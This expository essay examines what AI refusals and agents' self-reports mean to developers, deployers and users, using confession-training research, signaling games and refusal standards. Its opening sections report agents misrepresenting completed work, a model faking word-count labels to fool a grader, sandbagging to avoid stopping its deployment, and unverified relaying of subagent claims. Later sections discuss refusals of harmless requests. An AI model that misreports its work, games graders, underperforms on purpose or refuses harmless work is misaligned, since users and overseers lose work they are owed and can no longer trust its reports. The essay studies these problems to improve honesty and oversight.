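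Models' admissions of failure or partial completion seem to be much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports in two of its task types claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense if training rewards the appearance of success, because inventing a failure would then earn little reward. A user short of time would therefore do better to check the reports that claim success first.

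OpenAI is trying to reduce its models' false reports about their own work. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicts from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. These simulations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is about as large as the predicted improvement, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of the error. OpenAI also describes an internal case in which the model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model when using it as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks.

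### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a separate report that it has less incentive to distort. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

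During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though the true counts were different, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

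*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that tricks the grader of its answers might not trick the grader of its confessions. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. But even if a false confession also had a 50% chance of fooling its grader, an honest one could do better, because the model can point to the trick and the grader can easily check it. OpenAI tested this idea by training answers and confessions against the same weak grader. The model got better at fooling the grader about its answers, but it also learned to confess nearly every time it broke a word-count rule.

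OpenAI reports an average false negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the chance that the model disobeyed *and* didn't confess, not the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed. In 1,000 answers, it comes to 44 unconfessed failures. Using two invented totals for illustration, those 44 would be about 9% of the model's failures if it misbehaved in 500 answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in 200.

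OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model failed to detect. This suggests that the model rarely concealed errors deliberately, but it also means that confessions are weakest for the errors a user is least likely to have foreseen.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After the training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name the instruction it had broken, where before it had often said it was unsure. That looks more like a model becoming thorough and decisive than one giving up lying. On a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, confessions appeared to get worse. In most of the misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out its reason, which was that a score above 50% would have stopped its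 deployment.

Barak and colleagues also used monitors, which are models that look for signs of misconduct. They gave the monitors either the confession or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In many cases the monitors did worse with the confession, though in some it helped. A confession covers the questions included in its format, while a chain of thought may reveal something nobody thought to ask about. The tests weren't ideal for confessions, since some measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which isn't misconduct.

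Asking a model for a second report may not be enough to check the first. In the case study *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a prompt asked for a separate record alongside the answer, without any special training. The record repeated the answer's account, so the agreement between them was not independent confirmation.

### Reports about hidden aims and reasons

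Models can admit breaking a rule more easily than they can explain why they broke it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple mistakes and found that they also became more willing to reveal hidden objectives. But the researchers had stated those objectives in the prompt. They caution that the result might not extend to aims a model picked up in training, which it may pursue without being able to describe.

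Models can also confess to things that aren't true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers questioned models about quirks that had been trained into some of them. A control model with no quirk still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, largely shaped by the wording of the question. When an agent volunteers a report on work it has just done, an admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success. This doesn't extend to a model's answer to an accusing question about its secret goals, because the question may have suggested the answer.

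The same difficulty affects a model's stated reason for refusing. Most of the models studied by Li and colleagues usually gave ethical reasons. One way to test such a reason is to change the circumstances that supposedly made the request unethical and see whether the model still refuses. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tried something similar, training a model to explain which instructions would change its decision to refuse. For example, one instruction placed the model in a homework programme for children, and another described the user as a certified sex education teacher. Safety training had made refusals so stable that such instructions hardly ever turned an answer into a refusal, and the model never learned to predict that they would. A user told "I can't discuss this with a child" has no easy way to find out whether her age affected the refusal.

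### Evidence and testimony

A developer can treat all these statements as fallible evidence. OpenAI has thousands of confessions, knows roughly how often they are wrong, and can check some against logs. Even if one in ten is wrong, confessions are a good way to choose which conversations to inspect. A user usually has one report about one task, and checking it may mean redoing the work she delegated. She is likely to treat it as testimony, believing it because it comes from a source that should know.

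The developer is right that a statement such as "all tests pass" is an output with an error rate, and that a fluent, confident statement may be no more accurate than a clumsy one. The user is right that the agent should be able to report its own actions correctly. If it gives the wrong date for a battle, it may never have had the right one, but when it reports reading a file it never opened, the record that contradicts the report is already in its context. The user is also right to take the report as an assurance, because the product is of little use to her if she can't act on its reports.

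The two readings lead to different views of how serious a false report is. OpenAI's system card gives overclaiming success as an example of usually low-severity misbehaviour, compared with deleting important data or getting around security restrictions. That ranking is reasonable across all of the company's traffic, but it would not satisfy someone who had shipped a payments service because of an agent's false report that it had reviewed every file.

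Deployers can make the misunderstanding worse. If an app shows a green tick when an agent reports "done", the user may think the app has checked the work. Agents can also make it worse when they relay each other's claims. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helpers it delegates work to, without verifying them. The wording that reaches the user doesn't show that such a claim is unchecked.

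Automated checks could give users some of the developer's advantage. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same underlying model scored when asked to find unfaithful claims without the detector. A deployer could run such a check before displaying the tick.

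Showing users the confessions would be harder. OpenAI describes them mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and the user who asked for the letter would see "(12)" and "(18)" unless somebody passed the confession on. If one company passed confessions on and its rivals didn't, its model might well look the least reliable to anyone who took the lack of a confession to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

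## What common knowledge of a signal's meaning requires

A user will take the lack of a confession as good news only if she expects the company to pass confessions on. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used a game whose signals start out meaningless to show that expectations like hers can give a signal its entire meaning.

### Two opposite codes that work equally well

In Lewis's game, a sender sees the state of the world and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes the sender as following a rule that matches states to signals, and the receiver as following one that matches signals to acts. The payoffs depend on how well the act suits the state, and Lewis assumed that the players had the same interests.

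Suppose a developer blocks some requests as a precaution and others because they are prohibited. It can send a deployer one of two codes, A7 or B4. The deployer can then ask the user to reword the request, which is right after a precaution, or drop it, which is right after a prohibition. Both companies score 1 if the deployer does the right thing and 0 otherwise. (The codes and scores are invented.)

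| | Deployer rewords on A7 and drops on B4 | Deployer drops on A7 and rewords on B4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer sends A7 for a precaution and B4 for a prohibition** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer sends B4 for a precaution and A7 for a prohibition** | 0 | 1 |

Either of two opposite codes works perfectly if both companies use it. A7 is no better a name for a precaution than B4, so what A7 means depends on which code each company expects the other to use. If they expect different codes, the deployer misreads the signal every time, which is worse than guessing.

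The companies can also get stuck with a code that conveys nothing. If the developer sends A7 for every block, the deployer may as well ignore it, and if the deployer ignores the codes, the developer gains nothing by varying them. A model that answers "I can't help with that" for every kind of block is using such a code. The problem is worse when one cause is much more common than the others. If, say, 90% of blocks were precautions, a deployer who always reworded the request would be right 90% of the time and would have little reason to learn the codes.

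Experiments support this. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups playing the game quickly developed conventions without explicit agreement. They were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states were more common than others. Both difficulties apply to refusals, because refusals have at least six causes and ordinary requests far outnumber prohibited ones.

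*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses the same game to study how AI companies signal good conduct. Players with a shared goal will eventually settle on a code if at least one of them gets feedback on how well they are communicating. Refusals provide little feedback. A user who drops a harmless question after a refusal never finds out that rewording it would have worked, and the developer sees only that she stopped asking.

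Real codes also differ from A7 in containing words. Familiar words usually help because people can coordinate on the meaning that stands out to both of them, but a misleading meaning can stand out too. A deployer who sees "policy_violation" first reads it as ordinary English, and then has to replace that reading with OpenAI's more cautious definition.

Lewis called a pattern of behaviour a convention if everyone follows it, expects others to follow it and prefers to follow it as long as nearly everyone else does. There must also be a different pattern that they would have preferred if the others had followed it, as people who drive on the right would drive on the left if everyone else did. He also required all this to be common knowledge, because people can coordinate for the wrong reasons. For example, a deployer might respond correctly to a code only because it believes the developer's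 system sends the code mechanically and will never change. That works until the developer revises the code and expects deployers to adapt.

### How common knowledge differs from everyone knowing

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student in a class knows the instructor will be late but may think nobody else does. If one student says so aloud, this becomes common knowledge.

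The formal definition builds this up in levels. Let *E* be a fact, and let K¹(*E*) be the set of situations in which everyone knows *E*. K²(*E*) is the set in which everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *E* is common knowledge in the situations that belong to every one of these sets:

K\*(*E*) = K¹(*E*) ∩ K²(*E*) ∩ K³(*E*) ∩ …

Nobody can think through infinitely many levels, so Lewis looked for a finite basis that would generate them. A public event, such as the student's remark, is enough if:

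- everyone knows that it happened
- anyone who knows that it happened can infer that everyone else knows too
- anyone who knows that it happened can infer *E* from it
- people know that they share the same background information and ways of reasoning

Lewis treated the levels as things people had reason to believe, whether or not they ever thought about them. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because the beliefs might be false.

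In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge by which situations each person can tell apart. Suppose a deployer may or may not have read a developer's definition of a code. If the deployer has read it, they send a confirmation, which may not arrive.

| Situation | Deployer has read the definition | Developer has the confirmation | Who can't tell it from another situation |
|---|---|---|---|
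| 1 | No | No | The developer can't tell it from 2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | The developer can't tell it from 1, and the deployer can't tell it from 3 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | The deployer can't tell it from 2 |

In situation 3, both companies know that the deployer has read the definition. But the deployer doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived, so it can't rule out situation 2, in which the developer couldn't rule out situation 1. Aumann's test is to start from the actual situation and follow every such link. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation reached this way. Here the links lead from 3 to 2 to 1, where the deployer hasn't read the definition, so the fact isn't common knowledge.

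### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that having the developer confirm the confirmation may not help, however long the exchange continues. In Rubinstein's model, two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Their computers then exchange automatic messages, any of which may be lost.

The following version has the same structure as the example of two generals planning an attack in Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), but the numbers are invented. A developer wants to change what B4 means. If the change is ready and both companies switch to the new meaning, each gains 1. A company that switches alone, or before the change is ready, loses 10. A company that doesn't switch gets 0.

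There is a 20% chance that the change isn't ready, and only the developer knows whether it is. If it is ready, the developer's computer sends a message, the deployer's computer confirms it, the developer's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average.

1. If the change isn't ready, the developer doesn't switch.
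2. If the deployer receives no message, either the change isn't ready (20%) or it is ready and the message got lost (80% × 1% = 0.8%). The chance that it isn't ready is 20 ÷ 20.8, or about 96%, so the deployer doesn't switch.
3. If the developer sends a message and gets no confirmation, either the message got lost (1%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (99% × 1% = 0.99%). The chance that the message got lost is 1 ÷ 1.99, or just over 50%. In that case the deployer won't switch, as step 2 showed. Switching would cost the developer about 4.5 points on average, so it doesn't switch either.
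4. If the deployer receives one message but no reply to its confirmation, the chance that the confirmation got lost is again just over 50%. In that case the developer won't switch, as step 3 showed, so the deployer doesn't switch.

The same argument applies after ten messages or a thousand. The company waiting for a reply thinks its own last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, so neither company ever switches. The argument hardly depends on the starting odds. It still works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, which starts with a 51% chance of the state in which the first player sends nothing.

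Most people would surely switch after a few dozen confirmations. A commenter on *Contra Common Knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that they would treat "five or more" automatic replies as a single category and stop counting, which breaks the chain of reasoning. Another commenter replies that this seems to require common knowledge as well, because each player has to expect the other to stop counting.

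In other versions of the game, whether players can coordinate depends on how they communicate. In *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. A developer that briefs its deployers in separate groups is in roughly this position. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator gives both players the same kind of information, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough.

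Morris and Shin also point out that the difficulty arises because the players make their own choices. If both companies obeyed a rule under which the developer switches whenever the change is ready and the deployer switches after one message, they would coordinate 99% of the time when the change was ready. The rule fails when the companies can choose, because a developer that gets no confirmation is tempted to break it, and the deployer knows this. Programs execute the rule they are given, so an API code can work reliably between two computers while the people who run them still doubt each other.

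### A weaker standard

Since certainty is rare, game theorists also use a weaker standard called common *p*-belief, which Monderer and Samet (1989) developed in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) defines it for two people. A fact is common *p*-belief if both think it is at least *p* likely (say, 90%), both think it is at least *p* likely that they both think so, and so on.

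One can check this without going through every level by finding an event that, whenever it happens, makes both people at least *p* confident that it has happened and at least *p* confident of the fact. If such an event has happened, the fact is common *p*-belief.

According to Morris and Shin, if players can coordinate with common knowledge of the game they are in, they can nearly always coordinate with common *p*-belief, provided *p* is close enough to 1. Players who choose for themselves also need common *p*-belief to do this. How close *p* has to be to 1 depends on the stakes. In the invented example, switching is worthwhile if *p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10, so each company needs to be about 91% sure that the other will switch.

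With endless confirmations, the developer and deployer never switch, because whichever company is waiting for a reply is slightly less than 50% sure that its last message arrived. But if the developer sends one message and neither company expects a reply, the developer is 99% sure that the deployer has received it. A deployer that has received it knows that the change is ready, so both can safely switch.

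Confirmations make things worse here because each silence is a reason for doubt, and Morris notes that more information can reduce the degree of common *p*-belief. Asking deployers to confirm that they have read something may still be useful, since a real developer could telephone a silent deployer, which the game doesn't allow. But a single reliable notice may do more good than a long exchange of confirmations.

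### From the developer to the user

The meaning of a refusal normally has to pass through the deployer to reach the user. Suppose that 90% of deployers know the developer's definition of a refusal code, 60% of those show their users the reason, and 50% of those users read it. (These numbers are invented, and all deployers have equally many users.) The share of users who receive the intended meaning is

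0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%

Some of the other users may guess the signal's meaning correctly, but the developer can't assume that they have, because most users haven't understood it.

Teaching the definition to every deployer would help least, raising the share only to 30%. The share would rise to 45% if every deployer who knew the reason showed it, and to 54% if every user who saw the reason read it. For the share to reach 90% with all three steps equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time. The developer's own app doesn't need the first two steps, so the share there is already 50%.

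The 27% of users who understand the signal still can't count on the developer knowing that they do. If the developer knows only these averages, it is 27% sure that any particular user understood, so that user's understanding can't be common *p*-belief between them for any *p* above 27%. A user who also knows the averages will expect the developer to treat her as someone who probably didn't understand. If she rewords her request, she can't assume that the developer will see this as a sensible response to a precaution.

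### What a public announcement adds

Developers publish definitions of their codes on websites that anyone can read, but this doesn't make the definitions common knowledge in Lewis's sense. A deployer who reads such a page alone can't tell who else has read it, and a user who finds it can't tell whether the staff who review accounts follow it.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts matter because each person in the audience knows that the others are watching. This helps to explain why companies advertise during the Super Bowl when their product is worth buying only if other people buy it too. If the same number of people saw the advertisement privately, none of them would know that the others had seen it.

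An announcement can matter even when everyone already knows its content. In a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, several people are eating spare ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which both messy diners already know, and says that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone's face is clean. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then realises that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces, worked out that she was the messy one, and wiped her face at the first ring. At the second ring, both reach for a napkin. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's failure to move.

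A developer could come closer to a public announcement by putting the definition in the notice itself. Suppose a user and an account reviewer each have a 95% chance (an invented figure) of having read the notice, independently of each other, and both know this. If both have read it, each is 95% sure that the other has, and knows that anyone who has read it is in the same position. The definition is then common 95%-belief between them. A private explanation to the user could be clear and still not achieve this, because it wouldn't affect what she thinks the reviewer knows.

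Lewis's last condition is that people also draw the same conclusion from the announcement. If half the audience takes "flagged" to mean "probably harmless" and half takes it as an accusation, the announcement makes everyone aware of the word without giving them a shared understanding of it.

### When the sender and receiver want different things

Lewis's players want the same outcome, but developers and users often don't. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and can say anything without direct penalty. The receiver knows how the sender's interests differ from hers and takes this into account when interpreting the message. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer even the most informative messages between them must be.

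Suppose a developer knows how risky a piece of advice is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and issues a warning. The user decides how much care to take and wants her level of care to match the risk. The developer wants her to take a little more care than that, perhaps because it would get some of the blame for an accident. If she believed exact figures, the developer would exaggerate them, so she can't take an exact figure at face value. She can believe a statement that the risk falls within a broad band. The table assumes that all levels of risk are equally common and that the cost of a mismatch grows with its square. (The figures for extra care are invented.)

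| Extra care that the developer wants | Most informative warning that the user can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact risk |
| 0.05 | One of three bands: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, or 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | One of two bands: 0 to 0.3, or 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing |

With two bands, a user who hears "low risk" assumes the risk is in the middle of the lower band and chooses a care level of 0.15. If she hears "high risk", she chooses 0.65. When the true risk is 0.3, the developer would like her to choose 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the signals. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low", and above that it prefers to say "high", so it gains nothing by lying.

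The bands for lower risks are narrower because a developer that wants users to take extra care has no motive to understate a risk. Its reassurances can therefore be more precise than its warnings. If users think a company mainly wants to protect itself, they may learn nothing from even an honest and detailed warning.

With refusals, a developer may share an honest user's interests completely and still have to be vague with her, because misusers read the same notices. Crawford and Sobel's basic model has only one receiver, but a simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a precise explanation is worth 1 to an honest user and does harm *H* when it shows a misuser where the limit lies. If a share *q* of readers are misusers, precision is worthwhile on average only if

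(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × *H*, which is the same as *q* < 1 / (1 + *H*)

If *H* is 10,000, an invented value that might suit dangerous biology, the developer should be precise only if fewer than about one reader in 10,000 is a misuser. If *H* is 10, the developer can be precise even if up to about 9% of readers are misusers.

This conflict, like the dispute over whether Fable 5's safeguards should be visible, is about where the limit lies, so a developer can still make it common knowledge that a notice means "probably harmless, blocked as a precaution". The biology teacher most needs a promise that nobody will be penalised for rewording a request, but that promise is harder to make because misusers would rely on it too. A developer could promise only that a few reworded attempts will never close an account by themselves, though an attacker would then know how many attempts were safe.

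Rosenstock argues that a company's statement of good intentions works as a signal only if it reliably goes with good behaviour. A published rule about rewording would become credible as people saw the company keep it, particularly when closing an account would have been easier.

### How much agreement is enough

Developers, deployers and users can't realistically be expected to have full common knowledge of what a refusal means. Paternotte, in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, argues that most accounts of common knowledge are either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe what they actually share. His realistic version of Lewis's account is equivalent to a probabilistic form of common belief. An agreed meaning for a refusal is therefore best understood as common *p*-belief, with *p* high enough for the decision that depends on it.

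Many decisions don't require common knowledge of a signal's meaning. A deployer whose program retries after one code and shows an explanation after another only has to be right about what the codes mean. The result doesn't depend on what the developer thinks the deployer believes. The same is true of a user deciding whether to connect her email account. It is enough that both reliably interpret the signal as the developer does, and a developer would help them more by making its signals accurate than by making them widely known.

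Beliefs about other people's beliefs matter when the outcome depends on how someone else will interpret a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher gains 1 from an answer about cell division but loses 50 if a reviewer takes her rewording for a disguise and closes her account. Rewording is then worthwhile only if she is about 98% sure that the reviewer would read it correctly. If she would lose only 1 from a misreading, she needs to be just over 50% sure. Smaller penalties can therefore partly substitute for better communication. If the worst result of an innocent rewording were a request for an explanation, she could try again with only modest confidence in the reviewer.

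Changing an established meaning is harder, because many people have to change together. Morris and Shin describe a game in which each player wants to act as much like the others as possible, chooses from a continuous range of actions, and would benefit if everyone chose the best one for the circumstances. The players can all choose the best action if they have common knowledge of which one it is, but with only common *p*-belief, however close *p* is to 1, they can do no better than a fixed convention that ignores the circumstances. The market for AI models is less rigid, since a deployer can adopt better codes without waiting for its rivals. But a firm that uses several developers' models and wants its refusal messages to match what users see elsewhere may keep showing "I can't help with that" long after nearly everyone in the industry knows of something better.

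## Ways of fixing the meaning, and how well they have worked

Replacing "I can't help with that" would require a better signal and a way to get people to read it as the sender intends. Climate scientists, lenders, social media companies and programmers have faced this problem with their own signals. Some published definitions, some were legally required to give reasons, and others agreed on message formats or lists of hazards.

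### Definitions for probability words

The best-studied attempt to fix the meaning of such terms comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research. Its guidelines list seven phrases for likelihood and give each one a probability range.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
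| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The guidelines apply to the scientists who write the panel's reports but not to the journalists who quote them. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, many readers never see the numerical ranges, which the panel puts in an appendix. The ranges also overlap, so "likely" is technically correct for something that is 95% probable.

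For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each phrase stood for. The answers differed significantly from the guidelines, even when participants had the guidelines in front of them.

A later study by Budescu's group covered about 10,000 people in 24 countries. FERN reports that only 27% interpreted the phrases as the panel does, rising to 40% when people also got the numbers. Participants tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. For comparison, a number picked at random between 0 and 100 would fall in the range for "likely" 34% of the time and in the range for "very likely" 10%.

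Most people still missed a range they had just been given. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some participants may have been unable to suppress their own views about the climate, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. Some of the misses may therefore reflect disagreement with the scientists. A notice about a refusal could fail in the same way if a user understands that the developer calls her question harmless but doesn't believe the developer means it.

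Numbers help much more when they appear right beside the phrase they define. US intelligence agencies have a similar scale, and Wintle, Fraser and Wills, in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested ways of showing it to 924 people. Some participants saw the range in brackets after each phrase, some could click through to a table, some could hover over the phrase to see the range, and a control group got no numbers. Only the brackets helped substantially, with readings matching the scale 66% of the time, compared with 32% in the control group.

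Developers mostly define their refusal codes on help pages, which resemble the table that participants in the experiment had to click through to. The experiment tested probability phrases, so its figures don't carry over to refusal codes. But users have even less reason to look up a definition than participants in an experiment about definitions did.

Budescu (2016) recommended that the panel go further and let its authors print a narrower range where the data allow, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". Similarly, a refusal could show an error rate beside its label. With an invented figure, a notice might read "Blocked as a precaution (about 7 in 10 such requests are harmless)". The developer would have to estimate that rate by checking a sample of blocked requests. The rate would be an average over very different users, but it would still correct the belief that blocked requests are usually dangerous.

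Defining a word with numbers doesn't remove everything else it suggests. The panel recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for improbable outcomes, rather than positive ones such as "a small probability". In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people took the negative terms as a sign that scientists agreed less (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). The panel's definitions covered only probability, but readers also drew a conclusion about consensus. "Flagged" has a similar problem, since some users will hear an accusation however the developer defines it.

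### Reasons that the law requires

Lawmakers have sometimes required companies to explain a refusal. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't say only that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. By that test, an AI refusal that said only "This request violates our policy" would not give an adequate reason.

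The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, took the position in 2022 that a lender whose algorithm is too complex to explain must still give the specific reasons for denying credit. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest item on the government's sample form if it isn't the real reason.

This law applies to a chatbot's refusal only when the refusal is a decision about credit. Suppose a bank's chatbot asks a customer about her income, assesses her answer and tells her that she won't get the loan. The bank has probably treated her inquiry as an application, so it must give her a notice. That duty falls on the bank, as the deployer, and not on the company that trained the model. If the chatbot merely declines to discuss loans or an unrelated topic, the law requires no explanation.

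Even where the duty applies, the official commentary on the regulations lets a lender give "length of residence" as the reason without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how long would have been enough. The applicant learns which factor counted against her but not what would change the result. A refusal code such as "bio" gives about the same kind of information. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well applicants understand these notices or whether they use them to improve their applications.

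The European Union's Digital Services Act covers restrictions on what people post. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' material must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes material, or suspends an account, because it considers the material illegal or against its terms. The statement has to set out:

- the facts behind the decision
- any use of automated tools
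- the law or contract term that the company relied on
- the ways to challenge the decision

An ordinary chatbot refusal probably falls outside Article 17, because the model is declining to write something, not restricting what the user posted. The article fits better when a company takes down a conversation a user shared publicly, or closes her account over what she typed. The company must also count as a hosting service, and it is unsettled how far chatbots qualify. The novelist whose conversation with Claude ended would have a much stronger claim to a statement of reasons if Anthropic had suspended her account than if it had only closed the chat.

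There is encouraging evidence from social media that such statements help. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million posts on Reddit, a discussion site whose moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. People who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, so communities that explain their removals may differ in other ways. But later removals are a more relevant measure here than satisfaction, because having fewer of them suggests that people had learned the rule.

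European law requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database, but using the same form did not lead them to fill it in consistently. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed the 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure, that the structure didn't fully suit what platforms had to report, and that many records were inconsistent.

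### A refusal with a formal definition

Decades before chatbots, programmers tried to define exactly what a refusal means. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wrote standards for agents, which at the time meant programs that negotiate and exchange services with each other. One of its standard messages is called "refuse". According to FIPA (2002), a program that receives it is entitled to believe that the sender hasn't performed the action, that the sender considers the action not feasible, and that the stated reason is why the sender refused.

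The standard also gives the definition in logical notation. In a simplified version, let *F* mean that the action is feasible, *D* that the sender has done it and *I* that the sender intends to do it, and let φ be the reason. A refusal is then two messages in a row:

1. disconfirm(*F*)
2. inform(φ ∧ ¬*D* ∧ ¬*I*)

In the first, the sender denies that the action is feasible. In the second, it informs the receiver that φ is true, that it hasn't done the action and that it doesn't intend to. The sender may do this only if it believes what it says and believes that the receiver thinks the action is feasible or probably feasible. In FIPA's example, an agent refuses to reserve a flight from London to Munich because the customer's account has insufficient funds.

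Three features of this definition are familiar from chatbots. The reason may be the constant "true", which is always correct but gives the receiver no information, much like a null category in an API response. FIPA also warns that there is no guarantee the receiver will understand the reason. Finally, the definition treats every refusal as a statement that the action isn't feasible, even when the requester lacks the privilege to ask for it. The formal logic therefore leaves "I can't" ambiguous, and only the reason, φ, can clarify it.

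Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected in 1998 that nobody could test whether a program obeyed definitions like this one, because they depend on what the sender believes and intends, and a program's beliefs can't be observed from outside. Most programs have no list labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists might still behave differently. A designer could claim to comply with the standard just by adding a code comment saying that the program complied. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, still called compliance "impossible under mentalism", his term for defining messages by mental states, and noted that the approach had not been widely adopted.

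Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create instead. For example, when a seller's program quotes a price, it commits the seller to honour that price if the buyer accepts in time. Anyone with a record of the messages can check whether the seller kept this commitment, without knowing what the program believed.

His objection applies fully to trained refusals. When a model writes that a request is unethical, neither the deployer nor the user can check that this was why it refused, and even the developer finds it hard. The reason for a classifier block is easier to check, because the developer's logs can show that the biology classifier's score exceeded its threshold. An outside auditor with access to those logs could confirm that a "bio" code came from that classifier. The deployer, who sees only the code, still has to trust the developer.

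### "Rejected" in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agents built on language models now have a common protocol, Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after several such standards. Under the protocol, a program that delegates a task to an agent can access the states the task passes through, but not the agent's model, memory or plans.

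This avoids much of Singh's objection, since the protocol defines states of a task, not beliefs. One state is "rejected", which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as the agent having decided not to perform the task, perhaps because it "can't or won't proceed". The definition combines the two readings of "I can't". A status can include a message and the time but has no field for a reason code, and the message isn't marked as required.

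People who build on the protocol have started to narrow the meaning of "rejected". One library's documentation on Docs.rs explains the state with the example of a policy violation. The protocol permits this use, but a programmer who knows only this library might tell a user that she broke a rule when the other agent just lacked a tool.

Agent2Agent handles some other causes better. A task's state becomes "input required" if the agent needs more information, and "authentication required" if the user has to log in. In both states, the task stays open and can continue. A rejected task is finished, and sending it another message produces an error. These states separate causes by what the requester should do next, which is the distinction a user most needs.

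An agent can still refuse without using the state. In a sample program that Ghumare reproduces, the agent passes the request to its model, returns the model's text and marks the task "completed", so it would report a completed task even if the model wrote "I'd rather not help with that". An agent may also reply with a plain message and create no task, which leaves no state to set. Refusal codes in the developers' APIs can miss trained refusals for the same reasons.

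### Shared lists of hazards

When a refusal concerns safety, a common list of hazards could at least standardise the subject. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, has such a list for AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. It has twelve categories in three groups:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
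- nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards, which matter in some products and not others: specialised advice and sexual content

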